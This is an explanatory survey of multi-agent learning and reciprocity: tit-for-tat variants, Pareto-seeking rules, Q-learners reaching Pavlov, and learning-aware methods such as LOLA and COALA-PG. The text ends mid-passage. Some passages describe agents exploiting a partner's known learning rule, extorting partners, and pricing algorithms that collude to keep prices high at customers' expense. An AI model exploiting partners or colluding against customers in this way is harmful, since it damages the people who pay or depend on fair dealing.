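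Economists call a learning rule uncoupled if it doesn't use the other players' payoffs. It may use the player's own payoffs and everyone's strategies. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no uncoupled rule of a certain type can guarantee that players reach a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, even if the game has only one. The theorem has these conditions:

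- Players adjust their strategies smoothly and continuously, without any randomness in the adjustment.
- Each adjustment depends only on the current strategies and the player's own payoffs, with no further memory of the past.
- Small deviations from equilibrium have to die out at an exponential rate.
- The rule must work for a whole family of games, including every slight variation of a particular game.

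One of the paper's examples shows why this fails. Three players sit in a circle, and each chooses one of two moves, wanting to differ from the next player. In the only equilibrium, everyone picks each move half the time. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, player 1 has to change its mix, perhaps to 51% on one move, to keep player 3 indifferent between the two.

Player 1 can't see this change, so its rule has to keep it at 51% when the others are at 50%, since 51% might be correct. The rule therefore also keeps it at 51% in the original game, where 51% is wrong. The same is true of the other two players. Since no player corrects its own deviations, the equilibrium can't be stable.

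Hart and Mas-Colell's result is narrower than its title suggests. They note that uncoupled rules can reach equilibrium in some special families of games, including those solvable by repeatedly ruling out dominated actions. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is such a game, so selfish learners can reach mutual defection without seeing each other's payoffs. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria, in which players coordinate their choices.

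Randomness and memory help too. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if the game has one.

In a social dilemma, though, the one-shot equilibrium is the outcome that the designer wants to avoid.

### A rule that finds the best joint outcome

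Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, designed a rule that leads a group to the outcome with the highest total payoff, even if that outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium. Each agent knows only its own actions and payoffs. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and ε is now a small number that controls how often agents experiment.

1. Each agent keeps a benchmark, consisting of an action and the payoff it expects from that action. It is also either content or discontent.
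2. A content agent repeats its benchmark action. With a tiny probability, ε raised to a fixed power, it tries something else. For the general proof, the power must be greater than the number of agents.
3. A discontent agent picks any of its actions at random.
4. If a content agent repeats its benchmark action and gets the benchmark payoff, nothing changes.
5. Otherwise, the latest action and payoff become the new benchmark. The agent is then content with probability ε^(1−u), where u is the payoff it just received, and discontent if not.

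Marden and colleagues illustrate the rule with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 1/2 and mutual defection 1/3. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 2/3, and the cooperator gets 0. With ε = 0.01, an agent becomes content 22% of the time after a payoff of 2/3, 10% after 1/2, 4.6% after 1/3 and 1% after 0.

An outcome lasts only if both agents accept it. The chance that both accept it in the same round is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, for mutual cooperation, and about 0.2% each for mutual defection and for one agent exploiting the other.

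In general, multiplying the agents' acceptance probabilities adds their exponents, so the chance that all n agents accept an outcome with total payoff W is ε^(n−W). This chance is highest for the outcome with the largest total. Once the agents have settled on an outcome, they leave it at about the same low rate whichever outcome it is. As ε approaches zero, the group therefore spends almost all its time at the outcome with the largest total payoff.

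This takes a very long time. The table gives approximate figures for the prisoner's dilemma above when a content agent experiments with probability ε².

| ε | Rounds needed to settle | Rounds until the next experiment | Share of settled time in mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 5,000 | 60% |
| 0.0001 | 12,000 | 50 million | 88% |
| 0.000001 | 1.3 million | 500 billion | 97% |

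Two agents that exchange one file a day would need more than 30 years to settle with ε = 0.0001. A larger ε is more practical, but the agents then spend much of their time at worse outcomes.

The proof also requires that no group of agents be immune to what the others do. Marden and colleagues give a two-player example in which the first player affects the second but earns 1/2 from one action and 1/4 from the other, whatever the second does. The pair can stay at a total payoff of 3/4 even though 1 is available, because the second player can't get the first to change its action.

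Random changes in payoffs also cause difficulty, because under this rule any change is a reason for an agent to become discontent. *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) proves that a rule of this kind can still select the highest total payoff when the disturbances are independent and take only finitely many values.

Later work also allows a little communication. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026) describes a version by Menon and Baras in which agents tell each other only whether they are content. These messages can link agents that don't affect one another directly.

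### Why a selfish agent might not follow the rule

Marden and colleagues intended their rule for wind farms, where the aim is to maximise total power but engineers poorly understand how turbines affect one another's wind. A single operator can install the same rule in every turbine, but when agents have different owners, there is no guarantee that they all use the same rule.

If A follows the rule with ε = 0.01 and B always defects, A usually settles on defecting too. B averages about 0.39 a round, less than the 0.5 it would get from mutual cooperation.

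But B can do better if it knows the rule. It defects while A is discontent and choosing at random. If A settles on defection, B cooperates for one round, which changes A's payoff and usually makes A discontent again. If A settles on cooperation with a payoff of 0, B keeps defecting, and A stays content because it gets the payoff it expects. B has to wait a few hundred rounds on average for this to happen. A then cooperates for about 10,000 rounds, earning nothing while B earns 2/3 per round.

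Even when no agent cheats, an agent may object to the outcome because the largest total can leave it with very little. The total also depends on how each owner converts its gains to the 0-to-1 scale. An owner that stretches the differences between its own payoffs makes the group give those payoffs more weight. The rule therefore lets agents with a common goal coordinate without sharing payoffs, but it doesn't replace reciprocity between agents whose goals conflict.

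### Remembering only recent payoffs

Evolutionary models of reciprocity usually let players imitate others who earn more, so they assume that payoffs are visible. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2024) keeps this assumption but limits how many payoffs each player remembers. A player still compares its payoff with that of a role model, but both payoffs may come from a single round.

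The researchers simulated 100 players in the donation game. Each strategy responded only to the partner's last move. From time to time, a player compared payoffs with a randomly chosen role model and was more likely to copy one that had earned more. Players compared their average payoffs over all rounds and partners in the standard version, but only their last payoffs in the restricted version. The table shows how often players cooperated.

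| b/c | Comparing average payoffs | Comparing only the last payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52% | 37% |
| 10 | 98% | 51% |

Shorter memory also changes how often players can forgive defection. In a large population of generous tit-for-tat players with one constant defector, the others almost always earn b − c in their last round. The defector earns b if its partner forgave it and 0 otherwise. If players react strongly to any difference in payoff, they will copy the defector when it was forgiven, and it will copy them when it was not.

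In a long game, cooperation therefore resists the defector only if the probability of forgiveness, q, is below 1/2, whatever b and c are. When players compare averages, the limit is the usual 1 − c/b, which is 0.9 at b = 10c. For b below 2c, the last-payoff limit of 1/2 is the looser of the two, because players who see a defector's payoff of 0 don't notice how much it earns on average.

Remembering two payoffs instead of one makes a large difference. If b is greater than 2c, a defector with one payoff of b and one of 0 averages less than b − c, so it looks successful only if its partners forgave it both times. In a long game, the limit becomes q² < 1/2, or q below about 0.71. In simulations where players remembered at least two payoffs, cooperation was nearly as high as with perfect memory.

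These players need to know only a few payoffs, but some of those are other players' payoffs. If an agent can't see what others earn, it can't tell which role model is worth copying, so it has to try different strategies itself and compare its own results.

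## How is tit-for-tat built when defection is a pattern of behaviour and not one move?

In Coins, a common test game for learned agents, two players move around a five-by-five grid where coins appear in two colours, one belonging to each player. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The joint score is highest when each player collects only its own coins.

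When defection is a pattern of behaviour, as in the lake game Fishery, a single step doesn't show whether a player is cooperating, so copying the partner's last step would neither reward nor punish the partner. To play tit-for-tat, an agent needs a cooperative policy, a selfish policy that serves as punishment, and a rule for switching between them.

Tit-for-tat also needs memory, because the Coins grid shows where the coins are now but not who took the last one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the same point about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a policy that ignores the past can sustain only mutual defection. One bit of memory is enough for tit-for-tat in that game, but in Coins the hard part is deciding what to remember.

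### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich, introduced approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which several later designs build on. The paper uses the same two kinds of self-play as in Fishery. Agents trained on the joint reward learn to leave each other's coins alone, and agents trained on their own reward learn to grab every coin.

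When the agent, A, meets a new partner, B, it starts with the cooperative policy and then does the following:

1. After each of B's moves, A checks whether its cooperative policy would have made the same move in B's place. If so, B has gained nothing by deviating.
2. If not, A simulates many copies of the game from that point. B makes its actual move in half of them and the cooperative move in the other half. Both players cooperate from then on in every copy.
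3. The difference in B's average total reward is B's gain from the deviation. A adds it to a running total, the debit.
4. When the debit passes a threshold, A resets it to zero and plays the selfish policy for k steps. It uses further simulations to choose k so that B loses more than it gained, by a margin that the designer sets.
5. A then returns to cooperation, whatever B did in the meantime.

If B takes one of A's coins, the debit rises by B's gain, about 1. A's own loss of 2 isn't added, because the punishment only has to make defection unprofitable for B.

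The last step differs from ordinary tit-for-tat, in which an agent returns to cooperation only after its partner cooperates. Like Pavlov, this agent keeps offering cooperation to a permanent defector and loses a little each time. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment longer than the one before.

B provably does best by cooperating whenever A does, provided B would lose enough from mutual selfishness in every state to outweigh its largest possible gain from one deviation. The proof assumes that A knows the exact value of every move, that B's best response to punishment is to play selfishly too, and that any two cooperative policies work together and divide the total payoff in the same way.

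### Why it judges results instead of moves

Lerer and Peysakhovich compared their agent with a simpler one called Grim, which switches to the selfish policy forever as soon as B's move differs from the move Grim's cooperative policy would have made. The table shows average scores in Coins.

| Strategy | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a selfish partner | Cooperative partner's score | Selfish partner's score |
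|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −56 | 68 | 109 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 2 | −56 | 2 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −14 | 65 | 32 |
| Grim | 2 | 2 | −56 | 3 |

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat earns nearly as much with a copy of itself as two pure cooperators do, and a partner earns twice as much by cooperating with it as by being selfish. Grim does no better than a selfish agent, even when its partner always cooperates, because two cooperative agents may take different but equally good routes to a coin, and Grim treats the first difference as a defection. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat uses simulation to check whether the different route benefits its partner. The route brings the partner no extra reward on average, so the debit recorded against the partner stays near zero.

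The results were similar in a version of the video game Pong, where scoring gave the player a reward of 1 and the opponent −2. The best joint strategy is to hit the ball gently back and forth without scoring. Two copies of approximate Markov tit-for-tat averaged −2 each, compared with −1 for two cooperators and −7 for two selfish agents.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained new selfish agents against fixed partners in Coins. The agents took every coin they could when the partner always cooperated or was always selfish, but learned to cooperate when it played approximate Markov tit-for-tat. The same test failed in Pong because training was unstable, so the evidence that this strategy can teach a learner to cooperate comes from one small game.

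### The partner's rewards and its idea of fairness

To simulate what B gains, A needs to know B's rewards. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) points out that A needs them both in training and when it meets B. The file-sharing agents' delivery log would not be enough.

The agent also needs a model of the game accurate enough to simulate. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried replacing the simulations with a learned estimate of each move's value. Cooperative agents never take each other's coins, so they don't learn what such a move is worth, and small errors in the estimate add up in the debit. They needed a second round of training that included selfish and random moves, but the result still maintained cooperation less efficiently than simulation did.

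Even an agent that knows B's rewards may punish B for having a different idea of fairness. Stastny and colleagues tested this in a version of Coins with two kinds of coin. Players had to reach the first kind together to collect it, and it was worth more to one of them. Only the owner could collect the second kind. Always collecting the joint coins gave the highest total reward, but an agent trained to limit inequality would let the less favoured player take its own coin now and then. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat classified some of this behaviour as defection and punished it. It would likewise punish B for sending files only four days in five to equalise earnings.

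Their remedy is to give the agent several acceptable standards of fairness. Before punishing its partner, the agent checks whether the partner is following another of these standards, and if so, it picks a standard again at random. In a simpler repeated bargaining game, separately trained agents using this method failed to coordinate only when they had no standard in common. But a stubborn partner can exploit a flexible agent, because the agent ends up following whatever standard the partner insists on.

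### Rewarding an agent for matching its partner's niceness

Eccles and colleagues replace the two fixed policies with a reward for treating the partner as well as the partner treats the agent. They train two kinds of agent together. An innovator learns only from the rewards of the game. An imitator also receives an extra reward of

−(imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)²,

which is highest when the two are equally nice.

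To measure niceness, the imitator learns two predictions of its own future reward. One uses only the innovator's current state, and the other also uses the innovator's action. The difference between the two predictions measures how much that action helps or harms the imitator. The imitator adds up these differences over time, giving older actions less weight.

The imitator then uses the same network to score its own behaviour, as if it were in the innovator's position. It never needs the innovator's rewards, but it has to see the innovator's states and actions. The game also has to look the same from both sides, so in Coins the researchers swapped the colours in the innovator's view. The trained network gave an average score of −0.35 to taking the other player's coin and almost exactly zero to taking one's own.

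Imitators made selfish innovators more cooperative in Coins, but less so than approximate Markov tit-for-tat did in its own tests. The two studies used different versions of the game, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Eccles and colleagues think switching between two very different policies gives the partner a clearer learning signal than gradual matching does.

Matching has an advantage in games with more players. In Cleanup, five agents collect apples, which grow only if someone removes waste from a river, and cleaning earns no reward. The highest total reward requires some agents to clean while others eat, so there is no longer one cooperative policy that every agent can learn. With one innovator and four imitators, the innovator regularly went to clean the river and several imitators joined it. When copies of the trained innovator continued learning without imitators, they soon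 became selfish again.

The network is less reliable for actions that the innovator rarely takes, because it has few examples of them. Eccles and colleagues therefore also penalised the imitator for taking those actions. Without this penalty, results varied more from run to run. With the penalty but no reward for niceness, the group did no better than selfish agents.

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) combines a learned measure of influence with a running balance like the debit. The balance rises when the partner helps the agent and falls when the agent helps the partner. The agent earns extra reward for helping the partner while the balance is positive and for harming the partner while it is negative. Because the balance counts influence in both directions, either side can bring it back to zero, so punishment can end.

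In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners averaged −1.98 each. When an ordinary learner played the new agent, it averaged −1.06 and the new agent averaged −1.03. However, the method requires the agent to observe both players' rewards, and cooperation rose and fell during longer training. Zhou and colleagues explain that once the partner became predictable, its measured influence shrank towards zero, and the agent began to exploit it until the partner responded by defecting more.

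### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues return to separate cooperative and defecting policies in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (preprint, October 2026), but they try to build both from the agent's own rewards. Their agent uses its own values to judge the partner's position, much as the imitator uses one network for both players.

Agent A first learns to predict the moves of its partner, B. One network condenses the history of play into a short summary. A second network predicts B's move from that summary, the current state and a move A is considering. Both networks train on B's actual moves, with a penalty for sudden changes in the summary.

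A also learns a value function, usually written Q, which estimates its total future reward from its own move and B's move in a given state. It then evaluates Q with the roles exchanged, as if A had made B's predicted move and B had made A's. This gives two modified values:

- Cooperative value = Q(A's move, B's move) + α × Q(B's predicted move, A's move)
- Defecting value = Q(A's move, B's move) − α × Q(B's predicted move, A's move)

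The number α sets the weight on the partner's position, and it can differ between the two. A trains a separate policy to maximise each value.

The table applies this to one round of the preprint's prisoner's dilemma (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), assuming that A predicts B's move correctly and that α = 1.

| A's move, B's move | A's payoff | A's payoff with roles exchanged | Cooperative value | Defecting value |
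|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| C, D | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| D, C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| D, D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Cooperating raises the cooperative value by 2 whatever B does, and defecting raises the defecting value by 4. Because both players have the same payoffs, the cooperative value is their joint payoff. Any α above one third makes cooperation the better choice for the first policy.

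### When the agent switches to defection

Morri and colleagues base the switch on a cumulative sum, a method from industrial quality control that detects a lasting change by adding up small deviations. After each step, A calculates a shortfall:

shortfall = A's expected value if B had followed A's cooperative policy − A's value given B's actual move.

A adds the shortfall to a running total, which never goes below zero. When the total passes a threshold, A resets it, plays the defecting policy for K steps without adding to the total, and then cooperates again.

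The formula uses the cooperative values, but their role-exchanged part depends on B's predicted move, not its actual one, so it is the same on both sides of the subtraction and cancels out. The total therefore measures only A's loss. If B takes A's coin in Coins, the shortfall is about 2, which is A's loss, whereas approximate Markov tit-for-tat records B's gain of about 1.

This is why A doesn't need B's rewards, but it also means that A has no estimate of how much punishment is enough. K is fixed in advance, with no proof that it makes defection unprofitable. Morri and colleagues don't report which K or threshold they used.

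These settings determine whether punishment deters B. If the threshold is 5 in the prisoner's dilemma above and only immediate payoffs count, each defection by B costs A 3 points, so the second one triggers punishment. B gains 1 point from each defection, 2 in total, and loses at least 2 in each round of punishment, so K must be at least 2 to deter B.

But with K = 2, two such agents can start a feud. If B defects twice by accident, A responds by defecting for two rounds. That pushes B's total over the threshold just as A returns to cooperation. B then defects for two rounds, which triggers A again, and each agent averages 2 points a round instead of 3. A threshold of 7 would avoid the feud, because it takes three defections to trigger punishment and each punishment lasts only two rounds. B would still lose by defecting three times, since it would gain 3 points from the defections and lose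 at least 4 from the punishment.

The total may also fall over time. If A's cooperative policy defects 5% of the time, A expects only 2.85 points when it cooperates, so each cooperative move by B lowers the total by 0.15. This eventually offsets old accidents, but it also lets B defect once every 20 rounds without ever triggering punishment.

The preprint's experiments don't test for such feuds. They include no errors in moves or observations, and when two of the new agents play each other, both use only the cooperative policy. The switching version therefore hasn't been tested against copies of itself, which is the first test for a reciprocal agent.

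### Results against a standard learner

In all three of the simple games that Morri and colleagues tried, agents that always used the cooperative policy with each other quickly reached the highest joint payoff and stayed there across five runs. QMIX, an established method that trains agents on their joint reward, fell short of that payoff in all three.

A selfish learner could exploit the always-cooperative agent. The researchers paired the cooperative agent with one trained using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, because PPO agents had cooperated least in the earlier tests. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative agent earned 0.7 a round and the PPO agent earned 3.7.

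The table shows joint payoffs when the agent could switch between two policies. It learned both either in advance (the pre-trained version) or while playing against PPO, which was also learning.

| Game | Highest possible | Two PPO agents | Pre-trained switching agent and PPO | Switching agent learning alongside PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 ± 0.02 | 5.99 ± 0.02 |
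| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 ± 0.01 | 7.98 ± 0.04 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 20 | 14 ± 4 | 19.3 ± 1.7 | 16.8 ± 2.9 |

The prisoner's dilemma result is the strongest. Any outcome other than mutual cooperation gives a joint payoff of at most 4, so an average of 5.99 means both players cooperated almost all the time. The PPO agent had learned to cooperate with a partner that never saw its rewards.

The other two games provide less evidence. In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting together, and neither gains by being the only one to leave, so the agent only has to bring the PPO player to an outcome that is already stable. In the traveler's dilemma, both players name a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers differ, both receive the lower one, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. The agent that learned during play did better on average than a second PPO agent, but the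 ranges overlap.

### Cleaning a river, where switching didn't help

CleanUp-Lite is a small two-player version of Cleanup. Apples grow in an orchard on one side of a grid, and dirt collects in a river on the other. Each apple is worth 1 point. Cleaning the river earns no points, but it helps apples grow. A player can also zap a nearby partner, which leaves the partner unable to act for five rounds. The table shows averages from five runs in which one player always used PPO.

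| PPO's partner | Apples PPO collected | Dirt PPO cleaned | Joint welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another PPO agent | 40 ± 40 | 160 ± 40 | 14 ± 5 |
| Always-cooperative agent | 100 ± 60 | 160 ± 90 | 18 ± 5 |
| Switching agent | 80 ± 29 | 189 ± 22 | 16 ± 2 |

Switching produced no more welfare than constant cooperation, although it may have made PPO clean more. The order of the three is uncertain because there were so few runs and the ranges were so wide.

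The switching agent punished mainly by zapping. It attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, while the always-cooperative agent attempted 31,000 against the same kind of partner. But a zapped partner can't clean, so zapping also leaves fewer apples for the punisher.

Morri and colleagues conclude that switching helps less when the main problem is coordination. This may be partly due to how the agent calculates its shortfall, since A loses reward when B doesn't clean the river, whether B is free-riding or hasn't learned that cleaning makes apples grow. Punishment can discourage B from free-riding, but it is a poor way to teach B how the game works.

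### What the agent still has to see

In all of these experiments, both players see the full state of the game and each other's moves, but the agent doesn't see B's rewards. The method would suit file-sharing agents with a reliable delivery log. An agent that can judge its partner only from its own forecasts couldn't use it without changes, because the prediction network and the shortfall both require B's actual move.

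The claim that the agent needs no access to its partner's policy is also uncertain. One formula for training A's policy averages over B's move probabilities. A could use its own predictions of these probabilities, but the published formula uses B's actual policy.

Each experiment also has only two players. Morri and colleagues chose this limit so that only one other player could be responsible for a loss. With three or more players, A could know that someone had defected without knowing whom to punish.

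### When the two players' payoffs differ

Exchanging roles works only if A's own payoffs are a good guide to B's. Morri and colleagues argue that the players need the same actions and the same ranking of outcomes, but not the same numbers. They tested this in a prisoner's dilemma where one player's payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the other's were 9, 7, −2 and −4. Two always-cooperative agents still reached the highest joint payoff. The researchers didn't test the switching agent with unequal payoffs, so it is unclear whether its punishments would still deter a partner.

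The method can fail when the ranking differs. Suppose both agents are trying to cooperate and each file costs 1 to send, but B's files are worth 0.5 to A and A's files are worth 3 to B. With α = 1, A assumes that B also gains 0.5 from a file and keeps its own, although sending it would raise the joint payoff by 2. B assumes that A gains 3 and sends its files, although each one lowers the joint payoff by 0.5. Raising α above 2 would make A send its files, but B would still send files that cost more than they are worth.

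## Do learning agents become reciprocal without being told to?

Agents trained with standard reinforcement learning usually end up defecting against each other, as Morri and colleagues also found. Most exceptions depend on who the agents train with or what the designer builds into the learning rule.

### Why independent learners defect

An independent learner changes its policy to earn more against its partner's current behavior. It treats the partner as a fixed part of its environment, even though the partner is learning too.

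Suppose both file-sharing agents start by sending a file half the time, whatever happened before, with b = 3 and c = 1. Each earns 1 a round on average. Agent A finds that it earns 1 more in rounds when it withholds its file, because B's behaviour doesn't depend on what A does. A therefore sends less often, and so does B, for the same reason. By the time each sends a file only one round in ten, both earn 0.2 a round, even though each change raised the payoff of the agent that made it, given its partner's behaviour at the time.

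Memory alone doesn't solve this. When signals are accurate, an agent gains from cooperating only if doing so raises its partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by more than c/(δb), which is about one third here. At the start, cooperating doesn't change that chance at all. Neither agent has a reason to reward cooperation, because its partner doesn't respond to rewards yet. Once both always defect, an agent that tries cooperating for a round loses 1 and gets nothing back.

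*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) describes two difficulties. Each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning, and repeated games have infinitely many equilibria, including bad ones such as constant defection.

### Q-learners that find Pavlov

Q-learning is one of the simplest learning methods, and under certain conditions it takes agents from constant defection to cooperation. The agent keeps a table that estimates its future reward for each move in each situation, with rewards discounted by a factor of γ per round. After each round, it shifts the estimate for its last move slightly towards the reward it received plus γ times the best estimate for the new situation. It usually picks the move with the higher estimate, but with a small probability it explores by picking the other.

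*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that remember one round. They learn a table of eight value estimates, one for each of the two moves after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. Both players use and update the same table, so this is self-play in the strict sense.

In this example, agents play the donation game without exploration, with b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.6. The starting estimates favour defection in every situation, and both players defected in the last round.

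| Last round | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 4 |
| Both defected | 1 | 2 |

1. Both players defect and earn 0. The estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls from 2 towards 0. When it drops below 1, both players switch to cooperating after mutual defection.
2. The players now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 4 towards 1.875, its true value in this cycle.
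3. When that estimate drops below 3, both players start cooperating after mutual cooperation too. The estimate for doing so then rises towards 5, the value of earning 2 a round forever at this discount, so they keep cooperating.

The players now cooperate after matching moves and defect after different ones, which is Pavlov.

The process works only if the starting estimates are optimistic enough to make the players try cooperation, but within certain limits. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation started at 1 instead of 3, for example, defecting would always look better and the alternation would never end. Future rewards must also matter enough, with γ greater than (T − R)/(R − P), which in the donation game is c/(b − c), or one half here. As γ approaches 1, the condition becomes b > 2c, the usual requirement for Pavlov. With Axelrod's payoffs, γ would have to be greater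 than 1, which is impossible.

Bertrand and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that explore. If the agents explore rarely and change their estimates slowly, they very probably reach either Pavlov or the alternating rule from step 2. In simulations with 100 runs per setting, no run achieved cooperation when agents explored 20% of the time.

The shared table explains much of this success. Both players start cooperating together, so without exploration neither discovers what it could earn by exploiting a cooperator. They also never see a round in which their moves differ, so they don't learn to punish. Pavlov's defection after such rounds is left over from the starting table, which favoured defection everywhere.

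A second experiment is better evidence that learning can produce the whole Pavlov rule. Bertrand and colleagues replaced the table with a small neural network and first trained it against a random player, which taught it to defect. It then played against itself while exploring less and less. The network first learned to cooperate after several outcomes, including being exploited. Then, around iteration 6,000, it began to defect after being exploited, which completed the rule. The two players were still copies of each other, however. There is no proof for separate learners, but Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations from 2023 in which separate Q-learners also cooperated most of the time. Those learners switched between strategies but mostly played Pavlov.

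### When customers pay for the cooperation

Economists call the same outcome collusion when the players are competing sellers. Sellers cooperate by keeping prices high and defect by undercutting each other, so customers pay more when both cooperate. A strategy can pass all three tests for a reciprocal agent and still do harm, because the tests measure only the players' payoffs.

Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations by Emilio Calvano and others (2020) in which Q-learners kept prices high through rewards and punishments. They also cite a study by Stephanie Assad and others (2024) of German petrol stations, where pricing tools based on machine learning spread after 2017. Profit margins rose only where several competitors used the tools. This fits the idea that the programs learned to avoid competing, but we can't tell from margins alone whether they did so by punishing price cuts.

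The difference matters to regulators because a high price is harder to break when sellers punish price cuts and so make undercutting unprofitable. Learners without memory can also end up cooperating to some degree, but they can't punish a rival for what it did last round. A seller facing them could profit by undercutting but hasn't learned to. Petrol stations also display their prices, so price cuts are much easier to notice than in Stigler's model of secret discounts.

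### Strategies trained for noisy tournaments

An agent can also learn reciprocity from partners that already reciprocate. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies solely to score highly against more than 170 fixed opponents. For most of the training, they used an evolutionary algorithm that kept the ten best of 40 candidates, made altered copies of them, and repeated this for 500 generations.

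They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, both without noise and with a 5% chance that any move would flip. The table shows average points per move for some of the leading strategies.

| Strategy | No noise | 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Au and Nau's hand-written program | 2.857 | 2.573 |
| Neural network trained with noise | 2.864 | 2.534 |
| 16-state machine trained with noise | 2.919 | 2.515 |
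| Neural network trained without noise | 2.912 | 2.410 |
| 16-state machine trained without noise | 2.952 | 2.375 |

Without noise, trained strategies took the first 11 places. The best ones never defected first and quickly learned to retaliate, although nobody had told them to do either. With noise, Au and Nau's program won 75% of the tournaments, and strategies trained with noise took the next two places. Training with noise raised scores by about 0.12 to 0.14 points per move in the noisy tournament and lowered them by 0.03 to 0.05 in the noiseless one.

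A strategy trained for a high score may still cooperate poorly with a copy of itself. The best trained memory-one strategy was (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12). It always cooperates after mutual cooperation and forgives about half the time when exploited, but if it defects while its partner cooperates, it always defects again in the next round. If one of two copies defects by mistake, they take about 100 rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation, even without further mistakes, while two Pavlov players take two. Training against the chosen opponents apparently did little to reward recovering well with a copy.

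Hutter (2023), in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, later beat both the trained strategies and Au and Nau's program with a hand-designed one. He tested it against 239 strategies with error rates from 0% to 10%. It learns about its partner during the match:

- It begins with tit-for-tat. After at least five cooperative moves of its own, it forgives everything as long as the partner's unprovoked defections are less than two standard deviations above the number expected from noise.
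- It also estimates how often the partner cooperates after each of the four outcomes, and calculates the best response. It switches to that response if the expected gain is large enough and unlikely to be due to luck.

With 5% noise, an agent that cooperates 100 times should face about five accidental defections. The strategy forgives up to nine, so a partner can add about four deliberate ones. Over 10,000 moves, the partner can add only about 43, so the share of moves it can exploit falls from 4% to 0.4%. This leaves less room for occasional cheating than Au and Nau's program does. But the designer has to know the error rate, or the agent has to estimate it by comparing its intended moves with its actual ones.

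Hutter also argues that a good strategy should cooperate with copies of itself and make cooperation the best reply, as well as scoring well in tournaments. The first two goals are nearly the same as the first and third tests for a reciprocal agent. To meet them, his strategy needed extra rules for returning to the forgiving phase, and these rules slightly lowered its tournament score.

### Accounting for how the partner learns

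Harper's opponents were fixed, so the trained strategies never had to influence what a partner learned. Learning-aware training adds this by having the agent account for what it will earn after its partner has learned in response to its policy.

Suppose B sends its file half the time and doesn't yet respond to what A does. After each long match, B changes its chance of sending by one tenth of what it would gain per round by always sending instead of never sending. The table compares three policies for A, with b = 3 and c = 1.

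| A's policy | A's payoff if B doesn't change | B's chance of sending after learning | A's payoff after B has learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1.50 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Cooperate half the time after B cooperates, never after B defects | 1.25 | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.40 |

Against tit-for-tat, B would gain 2 a round by always sending instead of never sending, so B's chance of sending rises by 0.2. Against constant defection, B would lose 1 a round, so the chance falls by 0.1. An independent learner chooses based on the second column and defects, while a learning-aware agent chooses based on the last column and plays tit-for-tat, although it still maximizes only its own payoff.

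Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced this idea in 2018 as Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). A LOLA learner calculates how a small change in its own policy would alter its partner's next learning step, and how that step would affect the learner's own payoff. It needs the partner's policy parameters, payoffs and learning rule. In the example, A has to know that B sends half the time, how much B loses by sending a file and gains by receiving one, and how fast B learns.

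LOLA agents can also look too far ahead. When Meulemans and colleagues had two LOLA agents anticipate only a few of each other's learning steps, the agents cooperated. When the agents anticipated many steps, each tried to train the other to accept an unequal outcome, and both earned little. A new independent learner did accept such an outcome when it faced one of these policies.

In 2022, Chris Lu and colleagues introduced M-FOS, a method that no longer needs an explicit model of how the partner learns. It plays many games against a learning partner and learns by trial and error which of its own policies lead to the highest total reward. *AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 collection of such cases, reports that the researchers hadn't expected complex strategies to emerge from this kind of training.

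### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues use one agent with a long memory. Their method, COALA-PG, trains it in the following steps:

1. The agent plays a batch of games in parallel against a partner that learns independently.
2. The partner updates its policy using the whole batch.
3. They play another batch, and the agent still remembers the earlier games. This repeats many times, so the agent can see the partner's behaviour change.
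4. The agent then updates its own policy. It credits each of its moves with later rewards in the same game and with rewards in all the later batches.

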